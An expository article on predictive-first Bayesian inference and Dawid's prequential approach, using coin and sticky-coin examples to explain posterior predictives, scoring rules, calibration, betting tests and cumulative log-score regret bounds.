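# Predictive-first Bayesian inference: judging sequential models by their one-step-ahead predictions

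## Posteriors, predictions and two standards for judging inference

Bayesian inference is an approach to statistics that uses probability distributions to express what an analyst does not know, and revises them by the rules of conditional probability as data come in. It usually produces a distribution over a model's parameters, such as the bias of a coin or the weights of a neural network, and forecasts come afterwards. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), an introduction to the field, follows this order, presenting likelihood, prior and posterior first and predictive distributions as an enrichment. Predictive-first Bayesian inference reverses the order. It starts with a probability forecast of the next observation given all the earlier ones, and judges methods by how good those forecasts are. Some versions also define the inference itself through the forecasts.

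### A coin with a uniform prior

A model is a family of probability distributions for the data, one for each value of a parameter θ. For a coin, θ is the probability of heads, and the model treats the tosses as independent once θ is fixed. Suppose ten tosses give seven heads. The likelihood is the probability of those tosses, read as a function of θ: here θ⁷(1 − θ)³. The prior is the distribution over θ that the analyst chooses before looking, and a uniform prior treats every value between 0 and 1 alike. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product so that it integrates to one:

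posterior ∝ likelihood × prior = θ⁷(1 − θ)³ × 1

The posterior is the probability distribution over the parameters given the data. Here it is Beta(8, 4). A Beta(a, b) distribution has density proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1) and mean a/(a + b). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), and each head adds one to a, while each tail adds one to b.

The posterior predictive for the next toss is the average of the model's forecasts over the posterior. Each θ gives heads probability θ, so the average is the posterior mean, 8/12, or about 0.67. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, contrast this with standard frequentist practice, which forecasts from a single estimate of θ (here, 7/10 would be the obvious one). For one toss, the difference looks like a small pull towards one half. The effect of averaging is easier to see with two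 tosses. The predictive probability of two heads is 8/12 × 9/13, about 0.46, which is higher than 8/12 squared, about 0.44, because a head on the eleventh toss is evidence about θ and so raises the forecast for the twelfth.

The prior also affects the forecast, especially when there is little data. A worked example in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) combines a Beta(8, 13) prior, whose mean is 0.38, with four heads in seven tosses. The forecast probability of heads on the next toss is 0.43, although 57% of the observed tosses were heads.

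With the uniform prior, the forecast after h heads in n tosses is always (h + 1)/(n + 2). That formula no longer mentions θ. It is a predictive rule: a recipe that turns any observed history into a distribution for the next observation. Each forecast it yields is a one-step-ahead prediction, and multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole sequence:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

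So an analyst who writes down a predictive rule has specified a complete probability distribution for the data, whether or not a parameter underlies the rule. Petrone (2025) notes in *Bayesian predictive-based uncertainty quantification* that the choice of rule is formally unrestricted, but she lists some natural demands on it. One is that the forecasts should agree with the observed frequencies after many observations, and the coin rule meets this demand.

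### Terms for sequences and for scores

A sequence is exchangeable if its joint probability does not depend on the order of the observations. Under the coin rule, heads-heads-tails has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and tails-heads-heads has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12, even though the individual forecasts differ. Tosses under this rule are exchangeable but not independent, since the first ten help predict the eleventh. Fortini and Petrone stress that exchangeability describes the analyst's information, not the physical mechanism. For example, the mix of black and white balls in an urn is fixed rather than drawn at random, but the analyst does not know it.

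Parameters can also come from exchangeability. Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence has the same probability law as one produced by drawing a distribution from a prior and then sampling independently from that distribution. Judging that the order of the observations carries no information therefore implies a model and a prior, so the analyst need not start from either.

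A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. The coin forecasts are a martingale. The current forecast of heads is 8/12. After the next toss it will be 9/13 with probability 8/12, or 8/13 with probability 4/12, and the weighted average of those is 8/12 again. The forecast will move, but the analyst cannot expect it to rise or fall on average.

A proper scoring rule is a penalty for probability forecasts whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true distribution. One example is the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 2/3 for heads scores 0.41 if the coin lands heads and 1.10 if it lands tails. If 2/3 is the true probability, this forecast has an expected score of 0.64, while an exaggerated forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.84.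 Some plausible-looking penalties are not proper. If the penalty is one minus the probability given to the outcome, the forecaster in this example minimizes the expected penalty by forecasting heads with certainty.

If the true θ is distributed as the posterior describes, no forecast has a lower expected log score than the posterior predictive. Clarke and Yao (2023) go through the short proof in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*. The usual order and the reversed one therefore lead to the same forecast when the model and prior are right.

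Problems arise when the model is misspecified, meaning that its family of distributions does not contain the one generating the data. For example, a sticky coin might repeat its previous result nine times in ten, with no overall preference for heads or tails. If an analyst applies the independent-tosses model with the uniform prior, the posterior will narrow around one half as the tosses accumulate. One half is the correct long-run frequency of heads, but it is useless as a forecast, since anyone who has noticed the stickiness can predict the next toss with 90% confidence.

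### Two kinds of posterior recovery, and one-step-ahead accuracy

People who say that a method "recovers the posterior" can mean either of two things, and the sticky coin helps to keep them apart.

In one sense, recovery means matching the exact posterior. The prior, likelihood and data determine that distribution, but for large models nobody can write it down, so researchers approximate it and compare the approximation with a slow, trusted computation. This comparison tests whether the arithmetic is right. For the sticky coin the Beta formula is exact, so the analyst passes. An analyst with a Beta(8, 13) prior would also pass, because seven heads in ten tosses would still give an exact posterior, with mean 0.48 instead of the 0.67 from the uniform prior.

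In the other sense, recovery means locating the true parameter, so the posterior should put its weight near the value that generated the data. Testing this requires that a true value exists and that somebody knows it. Both conditions hold in a simulation, because the researcher picked the value. Outside simulations, either can fail. Clarke and Yao note that a posterior will converge, but not necessarily to whatever generated the data. They also describe a class of problems, called M-open, in which the analyst assumes no generating distribution at all. Their example is the complete works of Shakespeare treated as a string of letters, which has no true parameter to find.

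One-step-ahead accuracy is a different standard from both. The analyst forecasts the next observation, scores the forecast once the outcome is known, and repeats. This requires only recorded forecasts, recorded outcomes and a scoring rule. Checking against an exact posterior requires a separate computation based on the chosen prior and model, and checking against a true parameter requires already knowing its value. In this sense, only predictive accuracy can be checked from the data alone. The statistician Seymour Geisser argued in *Predictivism and Sample Reuse* (1975) that estimating parameters protects the reputation of applied statisticians because no observation is ever likely to prove them wrong, whereas someone who predicts is at the mercy of "a sly client withholding a random portion of the data".

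Geisser's complaint applied only to parameters that exist solely inside a convenient model. He considered both the speed of light and the total response of a finite population that a survey has only partly sampled to be at least potentially observable. He regarded estimating either one as a kind of prediction.

"From the data alone" also needs qualification. The analyst chooses the scoring rule, and an average over a finite run of forecasts is noisy. A score also means little by itself. On the sticky coin, forecasts near one half score about 0.69 per toss, the same as the best possible forecaster would score on a fair coin. The first analyst's shortfall becomes clear only when a rival forecasts "same as last time, with probability 0.9" and scores about 0.33. The data can be used to rank the forecasters being compared, but not to tell how good an untried one might have been.

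Goodness-of-fit tests also check a model against data, as a defender of parameters can point out. Clarke and Yao accept this, but argue that once we admit the model is false, the set of models that such tests fail to reject is usually very large, and the forecasts of those models can differ so widely that we learn little from a model's passing. They also acknowledge a drawback of the predictive standard, which is that the best predictor is rarely the most interpretable one, and scientists often have to trade one quality for the other.

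### Where the term comes from

The phrase "predictive-first" is recent. Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2025) use it in *Martingale Posterior Neural Networks for Fast Sequential Decision Making*, a NeurIPS paper, to contrast their approach with classical Bayesian neural networks. In a classical network, uncertainty about the next output comes from a posterior over the weights, of which there may be millions. They instead parameterise the one-step-ahead predictive distribution directly with a neural network and sample from it when a decision is due. An earlier version, *Scalable Generalized Bayesian Online Neural Network Training for Sequential Decision Making* (2025), described much the same idea as a combination of frequentist and Bayesian filtering, and its abstract doesn't use the phrase. Their usage is fairly specific, but the label suits a much wider body of work.

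Much of that work predates the label. The British statistician Philip Dawid recounts in *Probability, Causality And The Empirical World* that de Finetti ascribed meaning only to observable events and quantities. In the 1960s the statistician Harry Roberts noted that his colleagues had paid little attention to the forecasts that every prior and posterior imply, and tentatively suggested using them to select and validate models. Geisser made prediction the focus of his career, and Christensen and Johnson (2008) summarize his view as judging a model's success by the quality of its predictions. Dawid named the sequential version the prequential approach in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), and his University of Cambridge page traces it to a "positivist" emphasis on observables and on inferences that can turn out false. Supporters still have to argue for this view. *Prediction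 isn’t everything, but everything is prediction* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, includes a plea to stop teaching students that the posterior is the goal of Bayesian modelling, and to teach it as a step towards the posterior predictive.

### Three jobs for prediction

Work under this heading uses one-step-ahead predictions for three quite different purposes.

One is scoring forecasts, in which the analyst compares existing predictions, from any source, with what happened. Dawid's prequential approach and the contest over the sticky coin are both examples.

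Another is generating unseen data. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2022), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, treat missing observations as the source of statistical uncertainty, because anyone who had the entire population would know the parameter exactly. In the coin example, we simulate an eleventh toss that lands heads with probability 8/12, update the rule, simulate a twelfth, and continue for a very long time. The final share of heads is one possible value of θ. Over many simulated futures, the shares follow Beta(8, 4), the posterior from which the example began. This agreement rests on a theorem of the probabilist Joseph Doob. These predictions are never checked against real outcomes. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) describes this kind of prediction as done "with inference in mind rather than forecasting".

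The remaining job is setting the target of fitting. Here the analyst looks for a distribution over parameters that makes some loss on the data small, and builds that loss out of predictive scores. Fong, in slides that map the alternatives to standard Bayesian updating, writes the general recipe as a minimisation over candidate distributions q:

loss(q, data) + distance(q, prior)

In the coin example, every distribution over θ with mean 2/3 gives the same forecast for the next toss, whether it is a narrow spike or spread over the whole range, so they all get the same score. The second term is there to distinguish between them by their distance from the prior.

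A predictive rule that estimates a distribution well may fail badly at generating data or forecasting. In *Some cautionary tales about Bayesian predictive inference*, Dreassi, Leisen and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing a rule that defines the probability law of the data with one that only estimates an unknown distribution. One of their examples is the empirical distribution, which gives each past observation equal weight. It is a sensible estimator and converges to the right answer with enough data. But if we use it to generate coin tosses after observing only one, every later toss must match the first, because that result has probability one. If we start from ten tosses that include both heads and tails, it does produce varied sequences. It does even worse as a forecaster under the log score, because if the first toss is heads, the first tail incurs an infinite penalty.

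## The prequential principle

In his 1984 paper on the prequential approach, Dawid proposed turning each method of inference into a sequence of one-step-ahead predictions and judging the method by how those turn out. In *Prequential probability*, Dawid and Vovk (1999) later described forecasting as a game between Forecaster and Nature. At each step, Forecaster issues a forecast fᵢ, which may be a full probability distribution or something weaker, such as a mean, and Nature then reveals the outcome xᵢ. Their weak prequential principle is that a measure of agreement between Forecaster and Nature may depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes revealed, "and not further on the strategies (if any) which might have produced these".

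The words "if any" matter because a forecaster need not have a strategy. A weather forecaster might give a figure for tomorrow's rain each evening, and there may be no fact about what she would have announced after a week of different weather. In his slides *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, Dawid treats the forecasting system as a black box. The assessor looks at the forecasts it delivered for the sequence that occurred and ignores how it might have behaved on others.

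The order of events matters too. Each forecast precedes its outcome, so no observation helps to predict itself. Cross-validation, in which the analyst repeatedly hides part of the data and predicts it from the rest, also has this property. But *Prequential Analysis*, a tutorial at the machine-learning conference NIPS, points out that under cross-validation two observations can each help to predict the other. This can't happen in sequential forecasting because each forecast uses only earlier observations.

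### Two measures that use forecasts nobody made

Suppose a forecaster has a complete joint distribution P for a sequence of 0s and 1s, where xᵢ is the outcome at step i. The one-step-ahead forecast pᵢ is the probability of a 1 at step i given everything before it. P also implies a marginal probability πᵢ, the probability of a 1 at step i judged before the sequence starts. An assessor might demand that the average of xᵢ − πᵢ tend to zero. Dawid and Vovk give this demand as a violation of the weak principle, because the forecaster issued only the pᵢ.

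For example, suppose one forecaster treats every outcome as the toss of a fair coin. Another forecasts 1/2 as long as the outcomes run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and 0.9 forever after if the pattern breaks. If the outcomes alternate without end, both forecasters issue 1/2 every time. The fair-coin forecaster has πᵢ = 1/2 throughout, but the other is almost certain at the start that the pattern will break, so its πᵢ is close to 0.9 after the first few steps. Since half the outcomes are 1s, the fair-coin forecaster passes the marginal test and the other fails by 0.4, even though both issued the same forecasts for the same outcomes.

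A forecaster whose model is right can fail the same test. With a uniform prior on a coin's probability of heads, πᵢ is 1/2 for every toss. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the average of xᵢ − πᵢ tends to 0.2, even though the forecasts (h + 1)/(n + 2) correctly approach 0.7.

Significance levels also violate the principle. A significance level is the probability, under the forecaster's P, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one. It can't be computed from the record alone, even when the statistic can, because it adds up the probabilities of data that did not occur.

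Dawid and Vovk show how much this can matter. Let N(m, v) be the normal distribution with mean m and variance v. Two forecasters give the first value the distribution N(0, 4/3). After that, the first forecaster believes each value is drawn from N(half the previous value, 1), while the second believes the values are independent draws from N(2, 1). Suppose every observed value is 4. Since half of 4 is 2, both forecast N(2, 1) at every later step. If the test statistic is the latest value alone, its marginal distribution under the first forecaster's model is N(0, 4/3), and the chance of exceeding 4 is 0.00027. Under the second forecaster's model the chance is 0.023, about 85 times as large.

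### The strong principle

Without any significance levels, it would be hard to tell bad forecasting from bad luck. If outcomes exceed forecasts by 0.03 on average over a thousand steps, either may be the reason. To judge which, the assessor needs to know how large an error chance would produce. In general this depends on P, which the assessor cannot determine from the record.

The strong prequential principle deals with this difficulty. Suppose the outcomes and the forecasts both follow a common joint distribution P, so the forecaster is doing as well as possible. The principle requires the stochastic properties that justify a measure to hold whatever P is, at least in the limit of long sequences. Dawid and Vovk also describe this as collusion between Forecaster, who announces a probability, and Nature, who draws the outcome with that probability. A measure satisfies the strong principle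 if its behaviour under collusion is the same however Forecaster picks the probabilities.

For outcomes of 0 and 1, one such measure is

Z = Σ(xᵢ − pᵢ) / √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

The numerator is the total by which outcomes exceed forecasts, and the denominator puts it on a standard scale. Over a long sequence, Z approximately follows the standard normal distribution for almost any P, provided the forecasts do not settle too fast near 0 or 1. Dawid and Vovk handle this condition by fixing a large number in advance and stopping when the sum under the root passes it. If all thousand forecasts were 1/2, an average error of 0.03 would give Z = 30/15.8, or about 1.9. Chance would produce a gap that large in either direction about one time in seventeen.

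When the one-step-ahead forecasts are continuous, the assessor can record the probability that each gave to values below the one that occurred. If the outcomes follow the forecasts, these probabilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. This holds exactly for any P with such forecasts and for sequences of any length.

Even the string of 4s causes no trouble if we test a better statistic, the sum of all n values. Dawid and Vovk note that the two significance levels then become asymptotically identical. If the values are linked, the sum should be near 0 with a standard deviation of about 2√n, and if they are independent, it should be near 2n with a standard deviation of about √n. The observed sum, 4n, is roughly 2√n standard deviations above the expected value in both cases.

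### Calibration and the alternating sequence

The simplest calibration requirement is that the average of xᵢ − pᵢ tend to zero. A finer version groups the days by forecast, so that it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, cites evidence that experienced weather forecasters do well by this standard. He also notes that a forecaster who gave the long-run frequency of rain every day would meet the standard.

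The constant forecast of 1/2 for the earlier outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on passes the simple requirement, because half the outcomes are 1s. It also passes the finer one, because all the forecasts have the same value. Foster and Hart (2023) compare a similar constant forecaster with one who announces 100% on each wet day and 0% on each dry day. Both have a perfect calibration score, but under a quadratic penalty the constant forecaster's penalty is 0.25 a day, compared with zero for the other.

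The remedy is to check calibration on selected outcomes as well. A selection rule decides whether to include outcome i before that outcome is known, using any of the earlier outcomes and the forecasts so far. "Every second outcome" is such a rule. On the even-numbered steps of the alternating sequence, the average forecast is 1/2 and every outcome is 1. After a hundred steps, Z is 0 for the whole sequence but 25/3.54, or about 7, for the fifty selected outcomes. The rule must not use outcome i itself, because a rule that selected only dry days would make any forecaster who had given rain a positive probability on those days look miscalibrated.

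Checking calibration on selected tosses also shows that the model of independent tosses is wrong for the sticky coin, which tends to repeat its last result. Dawid observed that the forecasts (h + 1)/(n + 2) are calibrated in the ordinary sense on any sequence whose frequency of heads converges, so ordinary calibration hardly tests the assumption of independence. He suggested selecting the tosses that follow a head. With the sticky coin, the forecasts for these tosses stay near 1/2, but 90% of the tosses land heads.

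Requiring calibration under every conceivable rule would be too strict, because for any sequence some rule selects exactly the positions of the 1s. Dawid therefore requires calibration only under rules that a computer program could carry out, and calls this computable calibration. If outcomes follow P, forecasts from P are calibrated under each such rule with probability one. There are only countably many programs, and countably many events of probability zero have a combined probability of zero, so forecasts from P pass all of the tests at once with probability one.

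### Betting against the forecasts

Betting gives a stricter test. The forecaster offers to buy or sell, at price pᵢ, any number of tickets that pay £1 if xᵢ = 1 and nothing otherwise. A gambler starts with £1, chooses her stakes based on everything so far, and may not make bets that could put her in debt. If she buys H tickets at step i, her capital changes by H(xᵢ − pᵢ). The forecaster considers every bet fair, so if the forecasts are good, her capital should stay bounded. Dawid and Vovk call such a capital process a farthingale. It resembles a martingale, but its expectations come from the forecasts as issued, so it doesn't require an overall P.

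A rival's forecasts provide a way to bet. Let qᵢ(x) be the probability that the rival gives to outcome x at step i, and pᵢ(x) the forecaster's. The gambler stakes her money so that each outcome multiplies her capital by qᵢ(xᵢ)/pᵢ(xᵢ). This is fair at the forecaster's prices, because the expected multiplier is

Σₓ pᵢ(x) × qᵢ(x)/pᵢ(x) = Σₓ qᵢ(x) = 1

After n steps her capital is

Sₙ = [q₁(x₁) × … × qₙ(xₙ)] / [p₁(x₁) × … × pₙ(xₙ)]

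If the two sets of forecasts come from joint distributions Q and P, the numerator is Q(x₁, …, xₙ) and the denominator is P(x₁, …, xₙ). Her capital is therefore the likelihood ratio of Q against P, and its logarithm is the difference between the two accumulated log scores. Dawid and Vovk add that every betting strategy that starts from £1 and keeps the capital positive has this form, so a gambler who beats a forecaster with such a strategy is implicitly using rival forecasts, even if she never wrote them down.

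On the alternating sequence, suppose the rival gives probability 0.9 to a change at each step. When a 1 is due, a gambler with capital K spends 0.8K on 1.6K tickets at 50p each. She ends the step with 1.8K if she is right and 0.2K if she is wrong. Ten correct calls turn £1 into about £357. If the outcomes follow the forecasts, the probability that her capital ever reaches £c is at most 1/c, for any P and any such strategy. So if the forecasts are good, the probability that she reaches £357 is at most 1 in 357. The bound holds for sequences of any length, without the normal approximation that Z needs.

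Shafer (2023), in *Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting*, makes the prequential principle the foundation of statistical testing. A tester starts with one unit of capital and bets against the forecasts, never risking more than that unit. The larger the final capital, the more the bets discredit the forecaster. The tester may look at early results before deciding whether to gather more data, which ordinary significance tests allow only if it was planned from the start. The test doesn't depend on how the forecasts were produced, so they may come from a neural network or a physical weather model.

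Betting also explains why measures like calibration satisfy the strong principle. Suppose the gambler starts with £1 and bets so that each outcome multiplies her capital by 1 + ε(xᵢ − pᵢ), for some small ε. If the outcomes exceed the forecasts by an average of δ over n steps, then choosing ε = δ/2 leaves her with at least £e^(nδ²/4). She does not know δ in advance, or even its sign, so she divides her £1 among many values of ε, positive and negative. Her capital then grows without limit if there is persistent miscalibration of any size. This argument uses no probability distribution, but if the outcomes and forecasts come from a common P, fair bets can produce unlimited capital only with probability zero. Calibration must therefore hold with probability one, whatever P is. Dawid and Vovk prove similar results for the other measures they recommend.

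The betting test does not depend on where the forecasts come from, but it is equivalent to a test based on the distributions that could have produced them. In *Prequential Randomness*, Vovk and Shen show that a record of forecasts and outcomes passes the betting test for every computable strategy, in their sense of computable, exactly when some joint distribution could have produced the forecasts and the outcomes look random under that distribution. Rejecting the forecasts therefore means rejecting every distribution that could have produced them.

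### Why calibrated forecasters come to agree

Two forecasters can both pass the simple calibration test and still disagree forever, as Foster and Hart's pair do. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that any two sequences of forecasts for the same outcomes must agree asymptotically if both are calibrated on enough subsequences.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose two computable systems are both computably calibrated, but one's forecast exceeds the other's by at least 0.1 infinitely often. A program can select exactly those steps by running both systems. On the selected steps, the two average forecasts differ by at least 0.1, yet calibration requires both to match the same frequency of 1s. At least one system therefore fails to be calibrated on those steps, which contradicts the assumption.

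Dawid argued that we can regard the agreed values as objective probabilities for that sequence, without imagining repeated trials of the same event. They are objective only relative to a body of information. A forecaster who watches a barometer and one who sees only past rainfall may settle on different values, and each may be right given the information used. Dawid later added that no computable procedure can discover the agreed values for any given data sequence, and that some sequences may have no calibrated forecasts to agree on. The agreement is also asymptotic, so two forecasters who have been well calibrated over any finite stretch may still differ widely about tomorrow.

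### The Bayesian who is sure of his own calibration

A forecaster is coherent if no combination of their bets guarantees a loss. In the sequential setting, this means deriving every forecast from a single joint distribution Π by conditioning on what has happened. Dawid proved in 1982 that such a forecaster expects to be calibrated. For any rule that decides whether to select each outcome using only earlier outcomes, Π assigns probability one to the event that, if the rule selects infinitely many outcomes, the difference between their average forecast and their observed frequency tends to zero.

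The proof uses a running total of the selected errors, with the k-th error divided by k. Under Π, each error xᵢ − pᵢ has expected value zero given the past, so this total is a martingale. Its k-th term has variance at most 1/(4k²), so the variance of the total never exceeds about 0.41. A martingale with bounded variance converges, and Kronecker's lemma then implies that the average of the selected errors tends to zero.

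Dawid concluded from this that a coherent forecaster cannot recalibrate, even after persistent misses. Suppose a forecaster states a median for each day's maximum temperature in Denver, and over a very long run 80% of the temperatures come out above it. A coherent forecaster who trusts Π cannot make the natural correction of moving the medians up, because each median already took account of the earlier misses. Under Π, the misses are a run of bad luck, and the probability that they continue for ever is zero. Recalibrating would mean abandoning Π, which is incoherent. Dawid thought this clashed with Cromwell's rule, the advice never to give probability zero to something one considers possible, and it made him less confident that coherence applies universally. He recommended that forecasters treat their own distributions as tentatively as they would a computer program for medical diagnosis,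 and replace them on clear evidence of miscalibration. He admitted that the replacement was not guaranteed to do better.

Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, accepted the theorem but was not much troubled by it. He argued that coherence is only internal consistency, so a person who is certain of rain on every odd-numbered day and of no rain on every even-numbered day is coherent. He also asked Dawid what finite run of events should persuade anyone that a forecaster is miscalibrated, since no finite run constrains a limit. The betting test partly answers this question, because the gambler's £357 is already evidence after a dozen outcomes.

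### Outcomes that depend on the forecast

Dawid had left open whether some distribution might be calibrated on every possible sequence, which would have removed the conflict, though he doubted it. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none is. For any forecasting system, the chance of rain each day can be defined as a function of the system's forecast that never equals the forecast. For example, it might rain with probability 20% after a forecast of 80%. If the system then forecasts 80% infinitely often, the frequency of rain on those days tends to 20%.

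Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, describes a simpler version in which the outcome is 1 exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. Every forecast below 1/2 is then too low, and every other forecast is too high.

Under this construction, the coin rule (h + 1)/(n + 2) gives a first forecast of 1/2, so the outcome is 0. The next forecast is 1/3, so the outcome is 1. Then come 2/4 and a 0, and 2/5 and a 1. The resulting sequence, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, defeats the uniform prior but is easy to predict. Oakes's result is therefore that each fixed system has bad sequences of its own, which another system may forecast perfectly. This is consistent with the 1982 theorem, because Π gives its own bad sequences probability zero.

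Mark Schervish made a stronger claim in 1985. By Belot's account, he showed that every computable system fails on uncountably many sequences, the same ones for all systems, and concluded that failure is as normal as success. Dawid replied that such sequences must still be sparse in an intuitive sense, since any computable Bayesian forecaster gives the set of them probability zero. Belot uses a topological criterion instead. Two players take turns extending a sequence by a finite block of 0s and 1s. Whatever one player adds, the other can respond on every turn by playing against the forecasts until the average error is at least 1/4, either on the steps with forecasts below 1/2 or on the rest. The sequences on which a given system is calibrated are therefore negligible in the topological sense.

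Neither standard is neutral. Dawid's relies on the probabilities of the forecasters whose reliability is in dispute. Under Belot's standard, a typical sequence of 0s and 1s has no limiting frequency of 1s, so a set of sequences to which a fair coin gives probability one counts as negligible. Belot sees no special problem for a pragmatic statistician. He is arguing against the philosophical view that rationality requires us to be certain of our own calibration.

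Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, avoided Oakes's construction by letting the forecaster randomise. The outcome may depend on the whole history and on the forecaster's method, but not on the current random draw. The forecaster can then bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies on any sequence.

A simplified scheme shows how this is possible. The forecaster uses only the values 0%, 1%, 2%, …, 100%, and for each one keeps a running total of the errors xᵢ − pᵢ made when using it. The total for 0% can never be negative, and the total for 100% can never be positive. If some value has a total of zero, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise the totals must switch from positive to negative between two neighbouring values, say 49% and 50%, and the forecaster picks one of the two at random. With suitable odds, the expected growth of one squared total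 nearly cancels the expected shrinkage of the other, whichever outcome follows. In the long run no total grows faster than about a hundredth per forecast, and a finer grid lowers this rate. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, report that randomised strategies can achieve an error proportional to 1/√T after T forecasts, and prove that this rate is the best possible in general.

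The guarantee holds only if the draw is secret because, as Belot notes, the spoiling strategy still works if the outcome can respond to the number drawn. When the guarantee holds, someone using the scheme ends up calibrated even if they know nothing about weather. As Foster and Hart say, this casts doubt on calibration as a test of a forecaster.

### Assessing forecasts and choosing an aim

The weak principle on its own excludes very little. Dawid and Vovk point out that it allows both a criterion that passes every forecaster and one that fails every forecaster. The strong principle and the betting argument give reasons to prefer some criteria, but criteria that satisfy both can still disagree. For example, constant forecasts of 1/2 on the alternating sequence pass a simple calibration test, but the gambler bankrupts the forecaster.

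The principle also favours no particular way of producing forecasts. Dawid's slides allow for a posterior predictive, a single estimate refitted after each observation, or a weather forecaster's daily judgement with no system behind it, and the assessor treats all of their records alike. This is a limitation for some purposes. A scientist looking at the string of 4s may care a great deal whether the values are linked or independent, but she cannot find out from any measure that obeys the weak principle, because the forecasts are the same under both theories. If she wants inference to produce good forecasts, she has to justify that goal on grounds outside the principle and choose how heavily to count each kind of forecasting error.

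## The cumulative one-step-ahead score

The log score is one answer to the question of how heavily to count each forecasting error. It suits Bayesian forecasts especially well, because the scores of a Bayesian's one-step-ahead predictions add up to a quantity that statisticians already use to compare models. That quantity is the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model and its prior together give to the whole data set:

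m(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p_θ(x₁, …, xₙ) w(θ) dθ

Here w is the prior density, and p_θ gives the probability of the data when the parameter is θ. After t − 1 observations, the posterior density is w(θ) p_θ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / m(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Averaging the model's forecasts of xₜ over this posterior gives

m(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = m(x₁, …, xₜ) / m(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

If we multiply these forecasts together, each numerator cancels the next denominator, and only m(x₁, …, xₙ) is left. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

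Σₜ −log m(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = −log m(x₁, …, xₙ)

This derivation does not require the model to be true. Fong and Holmes (2020) point out in *On the marginal likelihood and crossvalidation* that the marginal likelihood of a misspecified model can still be read as a prequential score. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, called the Bayes factor, is also the capital of a gambler who bets one model's forecasts against the other's.

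Suppose a coin gives the outcomes 1, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means heads. Under a uniform prior, the probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so the four outcomes have predicted probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/5. Their product is 1/20, so the cumulative score is −ln(1/20) ≈ 3.00 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Integrating the likelihood over the prior gives the same product without any forecasting, since ∫₀¹ θ³(1 − θ) dθ = 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20.

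Forecasting 1/2 every time would have scored 2.77, so over these four tosses, assuming a fair coin was slightly better than learning. The best fixed coin has θ = 3/4, which gives the sequence probability 27/256 and a score of 2.25. We can identify this coin only after seeing the tosses, but it is a useful benchmark. Regret is a forecaster's accumulated score minus a benchmark's, so the Bayesian's regret against the best fixed coin is 0.75 nats.

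### A guarantee for every sequence

Suppose an analyst has several forecasting models and gives model k a prior weight wₖ. Her mixture gives the data the probability

m(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(x₁, …, xₙ)

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one term, wₖ pₖ(x₁, …, xₙ). Taking minus logarithms gives

−log m(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ −log pₖ(x₁, …, xₙ) + log(1/wₖ)

So the mixture's regret against any model on the list is at most log(1/wₖ). The proof makes no assumption about where the data come from, so the bound holds even if an opponent who knows the analyst's method chooses every outcome to make her predictions fail. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) states both this bound and a limit in the other direction. The mixture is a weighted average, so it can't give the data more probability than the best model on the list does.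 Its accumulated score therefore trails the best model's by between zero and log(1/wₖ).

A small prior weight on an alternative model is enough to limit regret, as the sticky coin shows. Suppose the analyst gives 99% weight to independent tosses with a uniform prior and 1% to the rule "same as last time, with probability 0.9". Her regret against the sticky rule cannot exceed log 100, or 4.6 nats. On a sticky coin, that rule gains about 0.37 nats per toss over forecasts near 1/2, so it typically overcomes its low prior weight within about a dozen tosses. The mixture then gives a probability close to 0.9 that the next toss will match the last.

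### The cost of learning a parameter

The bound says nothing directly about a continuous parameter, because a prior density gives zero probability to any single value. Sancetta (2012), in *Universality of Bayesian Predictions*, deals with this by using neighbourhoods. Let B be the set of parameter values whose expected accumulated score is within δ of the true value's. Then the Bayesian's expected regret against the true value is at most

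δ + log(1/w(B))

where w(B) is the prior probability of the neighbourhood. The bound holds for any δ, so we can choose the δ that makes it smallest.

For a smooth model, the expected excess score of a wrong parameter grows in proportion to n times its squared distance from the true one. To keep the excess below a fixed δ, the parameter must lie within a distance proportional to 1/√n. With d parameters, the prior probability of such a neighbourhood shrinks like n^(−d/2), and minus its logarithm is

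(d/2) log n + constant

This is the usual loss in score from not knowing d parameters. The same term appears as the complexity penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a common approximation to the marginal likelihood.

In 1,000 tosses with 700 heads, the uniform-prior forecaster scores 614.2 nats and the best fixed coin scores 610.9. The regret is 3.3 nats, or about 0.003 per toss, and the formula without its constant gives 3.5. A forecaster who always predicted 1/2 would have scored 693. The formula holds only when the parameter is away from the edge of its range. If all 1,000 tosses land heads, the regret is log 1001, or 6.9 nats, about twice the usual amount. That is the worst case, because the uniform-prior forecaster's regret is at most log(n + 1) on every sequence.

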